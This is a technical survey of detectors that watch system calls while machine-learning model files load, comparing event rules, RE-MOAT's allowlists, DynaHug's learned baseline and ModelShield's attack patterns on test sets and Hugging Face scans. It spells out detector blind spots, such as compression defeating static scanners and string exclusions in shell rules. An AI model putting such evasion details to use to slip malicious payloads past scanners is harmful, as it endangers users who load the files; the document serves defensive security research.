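A less complete monitor would have missed part of this chain. Python's `sys.settrace` would have recorded the Python functions that unpacked the archive, but not the shell or the connection. Running `strace` without `-f` would not have followed the chain past the first `clone` call. A monitor that followed only Python's direct children would have found `sh` but not `bash`. A network monitor alone would have reported that `bash` had tried to contact an unknown computer, but would not have linked the attempt to a model.

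## Deciding which processes are unexpected

A trace may show that a shell started while a model was loading. The defender then has to decide whether an ordinary load could have started it. Digregorio and colleagues define the problem in terms of actions, meaning anything a program does that involves the computer around it, such as reading a particular file or starting a particular program. If A is the set of all possible actions and A_exp contains those that are expected in a given situation, everything else is unexpected:

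A_unexp = A \ A_exp

They illustrate this with a text editor. When the user saves a note, the editor should write to the note's own file. It has no reason to write to /etc/passwd.

Malicious actions are a subset of the unexpected ones. A detector can therefore be right that an action is unexpected even if the action does no harm. Detectors for model files use four main methods to draw the line:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
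|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rule | Process and file events | Search for a few suspicious events | An alert | Flags harmless software that does the same thing |
| Allowlist | Actions during one phase | Compare each action with a list of expected ones | The actions that are not on the list | Flags new but harmless behaviour of a framework |
| Learned baseline | Counts of system calls | Compare the counts with those of harmless models | "Benign" or "malicious" | Flags a harmless model of an unfamiliar kind |
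| Ordered patterns | Labelled events in time order | Search for known attack sequences | The patterns that matched | Misses an attack that nobody has described |

### Harmless reasons to start a program

Loading a model rarely requires another program, but library lookup is one exception. Python's find_library function locates compiled libraries on the computer. According to *Finding shared libraries*, a page from an old edition of Python's documentation, on Linux this function tries to run ldconfig, which can list installed libraries; gcc, a compiler; and objdump, which displays the contents of compiled files. A trace might therefore show Python starting a compiler just to find a file.

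Looking up a library can start a shell. In an old version of Python's source code, find_library reads the output of ldconfig through os.popen, which passes its command to a shell. Whether a shell appears may therefore depend on the version of Python in the sandbox. Olbrich (2019), in *how to integrate python modules using find_library*, quotes a developer who says that soundfile, a package for audio files, relies on find_library. So Python could start a program while loading a speech model that needs soundfile, even if the model contains no payload.

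Frameworks may also look up the computer's hardware and operating system. Digregorio and colleagues allow Keras to run uname, a small program that prints this information, while it loads a model. Their list gives four possible locations for uname, probably because Python tries several folders in turn and each attempt is a separate execve call.

Build scripts, package installers and notebooks also start shells for legitimate reasons on workstations. They should not run in a sandbox where a script only loads a model, as long as the defender has installed the packages beforehand. A rule that would produce constant false alarms on a developer's computer may therefore work well in a sandbox.

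### Event rules

The simplest detectors look for one suspicious event or a short series of them. Some come from companies that monitor ordinary servers and workstations. The rule in Datadog's *PyTorch model loaded followed by shell execution* requires three events in the same Python process:

1. The process loads the pickle module, which the rule recognises from the names of the files it opens.
2. It opens a PyTorch model file, for example one ending in .pth.
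3. It then runs a shell such as bash, sh or zsh.

The order makes this rule more specific than a search for shells alone, but it doesn't establish that the model caused the shell. A script that loads a harmless model and then uses `os.system` to print the date would meet all three conditions. The first condition may also do little to narrow the search, because one of Datadog's example file names begins with `__init__`, and most Python packages contain such a file.

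An alert from this rule is meant to start an investigation. Datadog advises the analyst to find out where the model came from and whether anyone has changed it recently. The analyst should also examine the chain of processes and the shell's arguments and environment variables. In a sandbox, the trace already contains most of this information.

Elastic's rule *First Time Python Spawned a Shell on Host* produces an alert when Python starts a shell with the -c option on a computer where this has not happened in the past seven days. A developer whose scripts start shells every day therefore does not get an alert each time.

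This makes sense for a workstation but works poorly in a sandbox. If a defender tests two malicious models on the same machine in one week, the first could trigger an alert and the second could go unnoticed. The published rule also covers only macOS, while most sandboxes in this field run Linux.

The rule's other conditions can also make it miss unexpected shells. It ignores commands that contain "pip", "conda", "brew" or "jupyter", because package managers and notebooks often start shells. It matches these strings anywhere in the command, so it would also ignore a command that contains the word "pipe". The -c condition excludes interactive shells, which receive their commands after they start. The nine reverse-shell files that Casey and colleagues found contained code to start an interactive shell on Linux, so the rule would probably have missed them even on a Mac.

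Elastic's *Suspicious Python Shell Command Execution* covers Linux as well. It matches when one Python process starts shells with at least five different commands within a minute, and the commands fall into at least four categories. The categories include searching for files, downloading, listing environment variables and identifying the computer. A person or script exploring an unfamiliar machine might do all of these, but so might a legitimate set-up script.

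The threshold seems too high for model files. Ali and Case list four commands that the fake image-model add-on ran to learn about the computer, but these fall into only two of Elastic's categories. The reverse shell in the fake Qwen2 model needed only one command from Python.

Casey and colleagues wrote their rule specifically for model loading. Their tracer, which later papers call ModelTracer, searches for the system calls socket, connect, execve and chmod. Socket and connect are used for network connections, and chmod changes a file's permissions. It also searches for exec and eval, Python functions that run text as code. A researcher reviews each match by hand, and a more experienced colleague checks the result.

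The manual review is essential because the search matches calls regardless of their purpose. Its 72 false positives came from harmless sockets, and it would also match the execve call that starts uname. Casey and colleagues conclude that a good detector has to consider the purpose of a call. The list is also too short to catch every attack. Nambiar and colleagues built a payload that read system files to find out whether it was in a virtual machine, and ModelTracer missed it because reading files is not on the list.

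### RE-MOAT's allowlists

RE-MOAT reverses this approach by listing what a model may do. It has separate lists for PyTorch loading, PyTorch inference, Keras loading, Keras inference, and TensorFlow inference. Anything outside the relevant list is suspect, even if no one has seen it in an attack.

RE-MOAT first translates system calls into actions. The same call can represent different actions depending on its arguments. For example, mmap can reserve empty memory or give a program access to a file. An action also includes details such as the path, so reading the model file and reading /etc/passwd are different actions, as are starting uname and starting sh.

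In simplified form, the lists for loading look like this:

| Type of action | PyTorch | Keras |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Python's own files and the model's folder | The same, plus a few named system files |
| Change files | PyTorch's temporary loading folders | None |
| Start programs | None | uname |
| Use the network | None | None |
| Write to standard output or error | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for system information | The time | The time and general system information |

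Digregorio and colleagues built the lists by running harmless models and recording what they did. They began with 600 models that they generated themselves, 100 of each of six kinds:

- PyTorch models that contain their own architecture and use only built-in parts
- PyTorch weights for custom architectures
- weights for Torchvision, PyTorch's image library
- Keras models in the .keras format
- Keras models in the older .h5 format
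- TensorFlow SavedModels

Generated models may not use every part of a framework, so the researchers added about 1,000 models from Hugging Face. Whenever a model did something new, they investigated the cause by hand. If a library was only finishing its start-up, they moved that step before the recording. Otherwise, they considered adding the action to the list.

Before allowing an action that a harmless model had performed, the researchers asked whether a malicious model could abuse the permission. If so, they narrowed it, for instance by allowing particular files instead of a whole folder. This matters a great deal for shells because permission to run sh would let an attacker run almost any command, whereas uname is of very little use to them. If a harmless package needs a shell to find a library, the defender should permit only that exact command or complete the lookup before recording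 starts.

This manual check also uncovered a security flaw. Some harmless Keras models used TFSMLayer, a layer that loads a separate TensorFlow SavedModel from disk. Keras did this even in safe mode, although a SavedModel can contain harmful operations. Keras's developers confirmed the problem, which they already knew about. A list compiled automatically from harmless models might have included this behaviour as normal.

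Each list has only 4 to 21 entries, and the five lists contain 27 different entries in total. They can be this short because they describe frameworks rather than individual models, and because one entry can cover thousands of calls, such as all reads from the model's folder.

Checking one new action took between 10 minutes and 3 hours. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days. They did not have to change the lists when they tested several framework versions or installed ten extra packages. A future version of a framework could still perform an action that isn't on its list, and RE-MOAT would then flag harmless models until somebody updated the list.

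An allowlist can also miss harm that uses only permitted actions. An attacker can do little this way when PyTorch loads a model, because a payload cannot start a program, use the network or change files outside the temporary folders. It can still print messages, which Digregorio and colleagues accept because printing does not compromise the computer. They reclassified 18 files that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious as harmless, because the payloads only printed a message from Python.

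### DynaHug's learned baseline

DynaHug learns how often harmless models make each system call and flags a model whose counts look unusual. It does not use a list of good or bad actions.

The input is a summary from strace of how many times each system call occurred during loading. DynaHug turns this into two sets of numbers, called features. A presence feature is 1 if a particular call occurred and 0 if not. A frequency feature records how many times it occurred. DynaHug then scales the frequencies so that a call that occurs thousands of times does not make one that occurs twice negligible.

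The summary leaves out each call's arguments, so DynaHug can count execve calls but cannot tell whether one started uname or a shell. It has to rely on the other calls the new program makes.

Nambiar and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task, such as generating or classifying text. They borrowed the idea from research on Android apps, which found that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly. For each task, they collected the 2,000 most popular suitable models on Hugging Face and left out those that its scanners marked unsafe. They reasonably assumed that popular models are less likely to be malicious, but if a malicious model got through, the classifier would learn to treat its behaviour as normal.

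The classifier is a one-class support vector machine. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, but this one draws a boundary around examples of a single class, here the harmless models. The documentation of anofox-ml-svm, a machine learning library, gives the decision function as:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

Here x contains the features of the model under test, and each xᵢ contains those of one harmless training model. The kernel K measures their similarity. With a common choice of kernel, K is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. The formula multiplies each similarity by that training model's weight αᵢ, adds up the results, and subtracts the threshold ρ, which is the minimum total needed to pass. If the result is positive, the model is inside the boundary and counts as harmless, but if it is negative, DynaHug flags the model.

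A setting called nu (ν) controls how tightly the boundary fits. scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* describes it as an upper limit on the fraction of training errors and a lower limit on the fraction of support vectors. Training errors are harmless training models that fall outside the boundary. Support vectors are the training models with nonzero weights, so only they affect the decision.

Both limits hold because the weights must add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn), where n is the number of training models. With 1,600 training models and ν = 0.01, no weight can exceed 1/16, so at least 16 models must have nonzero weights for the total to reach 1. Every model outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most 16 models can be outside it.

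scikit-learn gives a small example with the numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1. With ν at its default of 0.5, up to half of the five numbers may fall outside the boundary, which means no more than two. The classifier places 0 and 1 outside and keeps the three similar numbers inside. For a model scanner, a default of 0.5 could mean rejecting up to half of the harmless training models.

Nambiar and colleagues tried values of ν from 0.01 to 0.5 and several kernels, and kept the combination with the best F1 score on a separate validation set. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the proportion of flagged models that really are malicious, and recall is the proportion of malicious models that the detector flags:

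F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DynaHug learns its boundary from harmless models alone, but it still depends partly on known attacks. Half of the validation set consisted of malicious models, which helped decide how tight the boundary should be.

The researchers also tested which features the classifier needs. This kind of test, which removes or adds parts of a system to measure their effect, is called an ablation. It used 2,025 harmless and 2,025 malicious models:

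| Features | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence only | 0 | 339 | 0.909 |
| Frequency only | 1 | 14 | 0.996 |
| Presence and frequency (DynaHug's default) | 1 | 14 | 0.996 |
| The same, plus pairs of consecutive calls | 33 | 1 | 0.992 |
| The same, plus pairs labelled by process | 51 | 1 | 0.987 |

Frequency accounts for the whole improvement, and adding presence to it changes nothing. One likely reason is that most payloads use calls that also occur in a harmless load. PyTorch already uses clone to create threads, so an extra process changes only the count. Even execve may appear in every trace, because strace normally uses it to start Python. In that case, the presence feature for execve is always 1, and only its frequency can show that another program has started.

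The frequencies of set_robust_list, clone and futex contributed most to a "malicious" verdict. All three system calls are connected with creating or coordinating threads and processes, which fits the idea that DynaHug detects additional processes. The counts also depend on the sandbox, so a defender who changes the sandbox would probably have to retrain the classifier.

The pairs of calls caught 13 more malicious models but wrongly flagged 32 more harmless ones. That would be a bad tradeoff on a public hub, where nearly all models are harmless.

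The differences in the ablation may be less certain than they look. Of the 2,025 malicious models, 2,000 were made by inserting one of only 84 payloads into a harmless model. The 339 models that the presence features missed may therefore contain fairly few different attacks.

The evidence for grouping models by task is weaker. In a smaller test, classifiers for individual tasks wrongly flagged between 4 and 7 of 200 harmless models, compared with 9 for a classifier trained without grouping. Chance could explain some of these small differences. Grouping also creates a practical problem because an uploader can choose the task label on the model's page. When Ali and Case tested DynaHug on models from other tasks and libraries, it flagged all of them, including the harmless ones.

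DynaHug's verdict is also harder to investigate than an allowlist violation. RE-MOAT can report that a model tried to start /bin/sh, but DynaHug reports only that the counts as a whole are unusual, so an analyst has to examine the full trace to find out why.

### ModelShield's ordered patterns

ModelShield searches for sequences of events that resemble known attacks. It has 195 patterns, which Ali and Case based on malicious models and on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The patterns fall into eight groups:

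| Behaviour | Patterns | Simplified example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | 83 | Read a login key, connect to another computer, send data |
| Lasting access | 21 | Change a file that runs whenever the user logs in |
| Damage to the system | 34 | Delete system logs |
| Running malicious code | 15 | Start sh or bash |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 7 | Start a mining program, connect to a mining service |
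| Remote control | 16 | Connect to another computer, redirect input and output, start a shell |
| Ransomware | 8 | Read a file, write an encrypted copy, delete the original |
| Gaining privileges | 11 | Switch to the administrator's user ID |

A pattern consists of steps that must occur in order, though other events may come between them. A step can specify details such as a file path, and some steps are optional. ModelShield goes through the events once and advances a pattern whenever an event fits its next step. A pattern matches when all its required steps have occurred. Loading and inference have separate event streams because an action may be normal in one phase and suspicious in the other.

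Order alone would produce many false matches. A harmless model might read /etc/hosts, which lists network addresses, and later connect to a server to download its weights. This looks like stealing a file and sending it away. ModelShield therefore checks whether the events belong together in three ways:

- **File.** If a pattern involves opening and then reading a file, both events must concern the same path.
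- **Socket.** If it involves connecting and then sending data, both must use the same socket.
- **Byte count.** The amount of data sent must be plausible given the amount read from the file.

Data can change size before it leaves the computer, so the byte count comparison allows for this. Suppose a payload reads a login key of 1,800 bytes. The key takes up about 2,400 bytes when sent in Base64, a common way of writing data as text, and 3,600 bytes in hexadecimal. Both are plausible matches, but a connection that sends 50 bytes is not.

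This check is useful, but it cannot prove that the data came from the file, because an unrelated message might happen to have the right size. It could also miss a payload that compresses the key or sends it with a lot of other data, since the total might then fall outside the permitted range.

Some attacks repeat the same steps many times. Ransomware, for example, opens, reads and rewrites one file after another. ModelShield looks for such cycles separately, since a pattern of fixed length would not capture them.

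The patterns can distinguish shells by level of danger. The remote-control pattern in the table matches only if all its steps occur, but the shorter pattern for starting a shell can still match if only the last step occurs. When the longer pattern matches, an analyst can see what the shell was for.

Short patterns may also match harmless activity. If Python looked up a library through os.popen, the resulting shell would fit the pattern for starting sh. Another pattern describes a process that creates a pipe (a channel between programs), creates a child, redirects its output and starts a program. Python may do much the same whenever it runs a program and reads the output. Both are inferences from the published patterns, and neither caused a false positive in Ali and Case's main test.

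The opposite error is missing an attack because no pattern covers it. To find such gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5, a language model, the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 found a scikit-learn model whose payload ran the `touch` command, and the researchers checked the trace and added a pattern for this behaviour. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, for example by flagging an ordinary search through Python's folders as hidden code, so a person has to approve each new pattern.

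### One example, four methods

The echo file, a PyTorch file that starts a shell to print "hello", shows how the methods differ. The shell is harmless, but a model doesn't need it. The table covers the case where somebody loads the file on Linux with PyTorch's restrictions off.

| Detector | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog's rule | Alert, if the rule recognises the file name | Inferred from the rule |
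| Elastic's first-time rule | No alert, because it covers only macOS | Inferred from the rule |
| Elastic's rule for bursts of commands | No alert, because there is only one command | Inferred from the rule |
| ModelTracer | Flagged because of execve | Reported for a similar model |
| RE-MOAT | Suspect | Inferred from the list for PyTorch |
| DynaHug | Probably flagged | Inferred from tests of similar payloads |
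| ModelShield | Uncertain | Inferred from conflicting evidence |

Only the ModelTracer verdict comes from a real case. Casey and colleagues found a model on Hugging Face that used echo to print "pwnd!", hacker slang for having taken over a computer. ModelTracer flagged the execve call, and after reviewing the file, they counted the model as one of 14 malicious ones.

RE-MOAT should flag the echo file because its list for loading PyTorch models does not allow any program to start. It would not flag a file that printed the same word directly from Python.

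DynaHug is harder to predict because its verdict depends on all the counts together. Nambiar and colleagues inserted a collection of payloads into harmless models. One payload only printed a greeting from Python, and DynaHug flagged all 1,000 test models with payloads from that collection. A shell makes many more system calls than a single print command, so the echo file would probably stand out too. However, the echo file is tiny and has no weights, so its counts might be unusual even without the shell. Adding its payload to a full model would be a fairer test.

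ModelShield should flag the echo file because one of its patterns consists only of starting sh or bash. But it at first classified the scikit-learn model that ran touch as harmless, even though that model used posix.system, which also starts sh. The published trace of the fake Qwen2 model also lacks the execve call for the first shell. This may be because ModelShield ignores processes it is not yet monitoring, and a new child process may start its shell before ModelShield adds it to the list. If so, ModelShield could miss the echo file, because its shell starts no second program.

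Before scanning unknown models, a defender can load the echo file in the sandbox to check that the detector reports the shell. If it does not, the fault may lie in the recording rather than the rule. A second test file that prints the same word from Python would show whether the detector responds to the new process or to the output.

The verdict on such a file should be "unexpected" and include the full command. Calling the file malicious would overstate what the shell did, but it should not pass as clean, because an attacker could replace "echo hello" with a harmful command without changing anything else about how the file works.

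## Accuracy on test sets and public hubs

Researchers have run several of these detectors on the same 336 model files, so their scores can be compared directly. Kellas and colleagues collected the files to evaluate PickleBall, and other teams have since reused them. The scores depend a good deal on which files count as malicious. They are also of little use for predicting accuracy on a public hub, where malicious models are far rarer than in any test set.

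### The PickleBall test set

To find harmless files that people use, Kellas and colleagues reviewed 400 of the most downloaded pickle models on Hugging Face and identified 16 suitable libraries. They collected 252 models for these libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month. The largest groups are 76 models from sentence_transformers, a library that turns text into lists of numbers so that programs can compare meanings, and 63 YOLO image-recognition models. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners.

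Ali and Case ran seven tools on the set:

| Tool | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 | 100% | 56% | 0.72 |
| DynaHug | 252 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PickleBall | 51 | 0 | 62% | 100% | 0.77 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 | 82% | 89% | 0.86 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 2 | 47% | 98% | 0.64 |
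| Fickling | 252 | 82 | 1% | 2% | 0.01 |

ModelShield was the only tool that flagged no harmless files, but it missed 44% of the malicious ones. The static scanners PickleScan and ModelScan had higher F1 scores. Their 16 false positives all came from harmless uses of getattr. ModelAudit's errors were more varied. For example, it flagged ordinary collections of weights as an attack on a known flaw, and the names of some model parameters as dangerous functions.

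Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT and five other tools on a slightly different version of the set. They found 253 harmless files in the published collection instead of 252. They removed three malicious files that work only on Windows, and moved one file to the harmless group because it contained no payload. That left 254 harmless and 80 malicious files. The researchers then scored every tool a second time after relabelling another 21 malicious files as harmless:

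| Tool | Original labels: harmless flagged (of 254) | Original labels: malicious missed (of 80) | New labels: harmless flagged (of 275) | New labels: malicious missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 38 | 1 | 17 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Fickling | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

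The two teams' results agree closely on PickleBall and ModelScan but not on Fickling. Ali and Case explain that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some pickle instructions. These failures explain the missed attacks, but not why Fickling flagged every harmless file. Perhaps a failed scan counted as an alarm for harmless files and as a miss for malicious ones. The teams also used different versions of Fickling, which can run as a scanner or as a restricted loader, so they may not have tested the same thing.

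For weights_only and PickleBall, a "false positive" is a harmless model that fails to load. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this definition is a little unfair to weights_only, since PyTorch's developers never meant it to load models that include their own architecture or depend on other libraries. Still, a user with such a model has to find another way to check it.

### Is a payload that only prints text malicious?

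RE-MOAT's two scores differ because of a disagreement about 21 files. In 18 of them, the payload uses eval to print a message. One contains a syntax error and stops before it does anything. Another compiles malicious code but never runs it, and the last tries to run a script not in the collection.

Digregorio and colleagues consider these files harmless because their threat model concerns damage to the user's computer, and printing causes none. They add that eval doesn't let an attacker do anything new here, since a pickle file can already run Python code.

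The argument for the original labels is that a model doesn't need to run eval while it loads. Somebody put the code there, and replacing the message with a harmful command would take a minute. A hub that wants to keep hidden code out of model files has good reason to reject all 18 files, as PickleBall and weights_only do.

The new labels suit a defender who wants to know whether a run harmed the computer, while the old ones suit a defender who wants to know whether a file contains code that does not belong there. RE-MOAT missed exactly the 21 relabelled files, so the new labels lower its miss rate from 26% to zero. They also give PickleBall 21 extra false positives, although its output is the same. Digregorio and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both versions.

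The new labels are the fairer test for a detector of unexpected shells. A payload that prints a message from Python starts no process, so a process monitor can't detect it. But this also means that a defender who relies on such a monitor will miss some files that contain hidden code.

### The 37 files that ModelShield missed

Ali and Case examined each of ModelShield's misses and found that many involved the same kind of harmless payload:

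| Cause | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload only prints text | 16 |
| The payload needs a package that the sandbox lacks | 5 |
| The payload works only on Windows | 4 |
| The payload fails because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
| The payload writes a file to an ordinary folder | 4 |
| The payload does something else that causes no harm | 3 |
| The file has no payload | 1 |

The "something else" row covers a file that opens Python's debugger and waits for the user, one that compiles code without running it, and one that rebuilds an array from data in memory.

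According to Ali and Case, none of the 37 misses was a classification error, because ModelShield never recorded a malicious sequence of system calls and then failed to flag it. This explains the fault fairly, but it does not help a user who receives a clean verdict. The nine files in the rows for missing packages and Windows are the most worrying, since their payloads could work on another computer. After the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught 52 of the 84 files, which raised its recall to 62% and its F1 to 0.76, still below PickleScan's.

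The four payloads that write files create text files with names like p0wn3d.txt in places where a program may normally write. This matches none of ModelShield's patterns, but RE-MOAT's allowlist for PyTorch does not permit it. RE-MOAT should therefore flag all four payloads, and none of them is among its 21 misses.

### DynaHug on familiar and unfamiliar models

DynaHug flagged every file in the PickleBall set, which makes its verdicts there useless. Nambiar and colleagues had obtained nearly perfect scores in their own tests, with a separate classifier for each of three tasks:

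| Task | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 14 of 2,025 | 0.9963 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 15 of 2,004 | 0.9893 |
| Feature extraction (turning text into numbers for other programs) | 18 of 2,017 | 10 of 2,017 | 0.9930 |

Only 46 of the malicious models in these tests were real; the rest were harmless models with an inserted payload. DynaHug caught 42 of the 46, and all four misses were among the 17 feature-extraction models. It caught all 25 real malicious text-generation models, but that result is not fully independent, because the researchers report that they had already used 12 of the 25 to help choose the classifier's settings.

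On the same text-generation models, PickleScan and ModelScan flagged no harmless models but caught only 1,067 of the 2,025 malicious ones. They found all 1,000 models with payloads from a known collection. They found only 44 of another 1,000 whose payloads ran commands through little-known Python packages, while DynaHug found 986. The scanners' denylists did not include these packages, so the test shows the advantage of monitoring behaviour.

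Nambiar and colleagues also gave the traces to two language models instead of the classifier. GPT-5.2 missed 221 malicious models and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.94. The much smaller Llama 3.1 missed 15 malicious models but wrongly flagged 1,337 of the 2,025 harmless ones.

Ali and Case attribute DynaHug's failure on the PickleBall set to the types of model in it. They used the classifier for text-generation models, while the set includes image-recognition, speech and other models. A classifier trained on one kind of model may classify every other kind as abnormal. This mismatch between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

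Model type may not fully explain this, because DynaHug also flagged the set's many text models whose files hold little besides weights, and loading those should look much like loading a text generator. Traces also depend on the software and hardware, as Nambiar and colleagues note, so moving the classifier to another machine could make every trace look unusual.

A result from another test fits this explanation. Ali and Case ran DynaHug on malicious models from Hugging Face and on one harmless PyTorch model, and it gave all of them the same score. DynaHug scores a file by its similarity to the training models. With a common choice of kernel, any file that resembles none of them gets a score close to −ρ, the negative of the threshold. One would therefore expect identical scores if all the traces were far from the training data. This is an inference, since a different kernel would behave differently,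 but it suggests that defenders should check that DynaHug passes some known harmless models after they install it.

### Conflicting figures for ModelTracer

Published reports of false positives from ModelTracer, the tracer by Casey's team, seem to contradict each other. Ali and Case write that 84% of the models it flagged were false positives. Kellas and colleagues report no false positives among 252 harmless files, and Digregorio and colleagues report one among 254. Nambiar and colleagues criticise its high false-positive rate and show a harmless model that it flagged, but their results table lists no false positives among 2,025.

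Most of the conflict disappears with the original counts from Casey and colleagues, who traced 12,973 models and confirmed 14 as malicious. Two different percentages follow:

- Of ModelTracer's 86 alerts, 72 were wrong, which is 84%. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate.
- Of the roughly 12,959 harmless models, ModelTracer flagged 72, which is 0.56%. This is the false-positive rate.

Both figures are correct. The first describes the work of an analyst reviewing the alerts, and the second is the chance that a harmless model triggers one. They differ so much because almost all the models were harmless.

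At a rate of 0.56%, 252 files would produce about 1.4 false positives on average, with roughly a one in four chance of none, so the result from Kellas and colleagues is unsurprising. Digregorio and colleagues report a single false positive, the language model they moved to the harmless group because it had no payload. The original labels classed it as malicious, so the same alert counted as a correct detection.

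About 11 false positives would be expected in 2,025 files, so chance does not explain why there were none. The false positives come from a harmless network check that happens only with some models and packages, so the rate can easily vary between sandboxes.

ModelTracer's larger weakness is that it missed 40 of the 84 malicious files in tests by Kellas and colleagues, mainly because it does not flag reading or writing files.

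### Attacks that the detectors had not seen before

The malicious files in the PickleBall set use well-known methods. To find out how RE-MOAT would handle new ones, Digregorio and colleagues installed old versions of the frameworks, or switched off their protections, and exploited flaws that the developers have since fixed. RE-MOAT has no rules for particular flaws, so these attacks could stand in for new ones. The researchers did not change the allowlists after building the attacks.

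The team began with four published attacks that misuse TensorFlow's own operations during inference. One creates a Python file that takes the place of a common library. Another sends a private login key to the attacker, and a third contacts the attacker's server to reveal the victim's internet address. The last adds the attacker's key to the victim's list of permitted logins so the attacker can log in later. The team then built versions of these attacks around eight known flaws, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch, and around the Keras layer that loads a separate TensorFlow model. Three of the flaws allowed only part of one attack, such as writing the login key. This produced 31 attacks in all, and RE-MOAT detected every one.

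The test is good evidence that RE-MOAT does not depend on how an attack gets in. But it covers only four kinds of harm, all of which require file or network actions that are not on the allowlists.

Ali and Case ran the same four TensorFlow attacks. ModelShield detected all four from file and network activity, and the evidence the researchers list does not include the launch of a new program. Even the attack named "Shell Access" only wrote a login key and contacted the attacker. A monitor that recorded only shells would probably have missed all four attacks.

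The other 25 attacks in their test were pickle files in various disguises. Fifteen used different functions to run the payload, and ten used unusual packaging or ways of loading it:

| Type of attack | Number | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different functions | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Unusual packaging or loading | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
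| TensorFlow operations | 4 | 0 | Not supported | Not supported | 0 | 4 |

Compression alone defeated the static scanners. All four missed all five joblib files, which differed only in compression method. In the last row, ModelScan flagged two of the TensorFlow attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but Ali and Case did not count these as detections because both tools gave the same warnings for harmless models with the same operations.

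ModelShield detected all 29 attacks, but the 25 pickle files carried the same kind of payload, which reads a private login key. They test whether a disguise can hide one behaviour from ModelShield, and provide little evidence of how many different behaviours it recognises.

### Scans of public hubs

RE-MOAT and ModelShield have both scanned large numbers of public models:

| Scan | Number scanned | Malicious | Rate |
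|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT on Hugging Face, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 files | 23 | 1 in 3,390 |
| ModelShield on Hugging Face, March 25 to May 5, 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | 1 in 2,561 |
| ModelShield on ModelScope and Kaggle, same period | 40,000 models | 0 | – |
| ModelShield on Hugging Face, continued to August 19, 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | 1 in 2,135 |

ModelScope is a Chinese model hub, and Kaggle is a data science site that also hosts models. The rates are not strictly comparable because one scan counted files and the others counted models. RE-MOAT tested only loading, and only with PyTorch and Keras files.

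Digregorio and colleagues inspected all 23 files that RE-MOAT flagged and confirmed that they were malicious. Some ran operating system commands, and others opened reverse shells. This is stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate than the PickleBall set provides, because it comes from about 300 times as many harmless files. Ali and Case give the number of confirmed malicious models but not the total number of alerts, so their scan does not yield a comparable rate.

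Most of the 41 models that ModelShield found in the first scan seem to be demonstrations. Many have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and nine came from one account whose uploads tried different ways around scanners. When detected, 35 of the 41 had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware: the fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell, and the fake image-model add-on that collected details about the computer.

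The longer run found two more malicious models. One was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started shells while it loaded. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, by which time it had 126 downloads. The other was disguised as a Llama model. It searched the administrator's command history for passwords and keys, gathered information about the computer and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield found it after three hours, and Hugging Face disabled access after the researchers reported it. Counting only these four cases, real malware made up about 1 in 82,000 of the Hugging Face models scanned.

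Demonstrations still matter as tests of the hub's defences. When Ali and Case scanned the 41 models, Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still online.

### Why hub scans cannot measure recall

Nobody can calculate a detector's recall on a hub without knowing how many malicious models the hub contains. Researchers inspect the models their detector flags but rarely inspect the others, so a missed attack normally stays unknown.

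The same problem affects comparisons that use only models found by one detector. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelShield caught 100%, but only because the list consists of its own detections.

Fickling caught all 19 plain pickle files and ModelAudit caught all 22 of the others, so running both would have caught all 41 models. This seems to conflict with Ali and Case's statement that some of the models escaped every other scanner they tested. The drawback of running both would be false positives, since each tool flagged many harmless files in the PickleBall set.

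Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models to look for attacks that ModelShield had missed. At least one scanner flagged 565 of the models. The researchers inspected all 565 by hand and found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had detected. Two of the three models it missed crashed the framework before their payloads could run. The third only read a sensitive file, which matched none of ModelShield's patterns.

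This gives a recall of 63%, close to the 62% on the PickleBall set after the missing packages were installed. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only eight models, and a standard 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%. The true recall may well be lower, because the check cannot detect malicious models that both ModelShield and the static scanners missed.

Casey and colleagues inspected 383 randomly chosen models by hand, found nothing malicious, and concluded that ModelTracer had missed nothing. The sample is too small for that conclusion. If about 100 of the 12,973 models in the full collection (0.78%) had been malicious, a random sample of 383 would still have contained none of them about 5% of the time.

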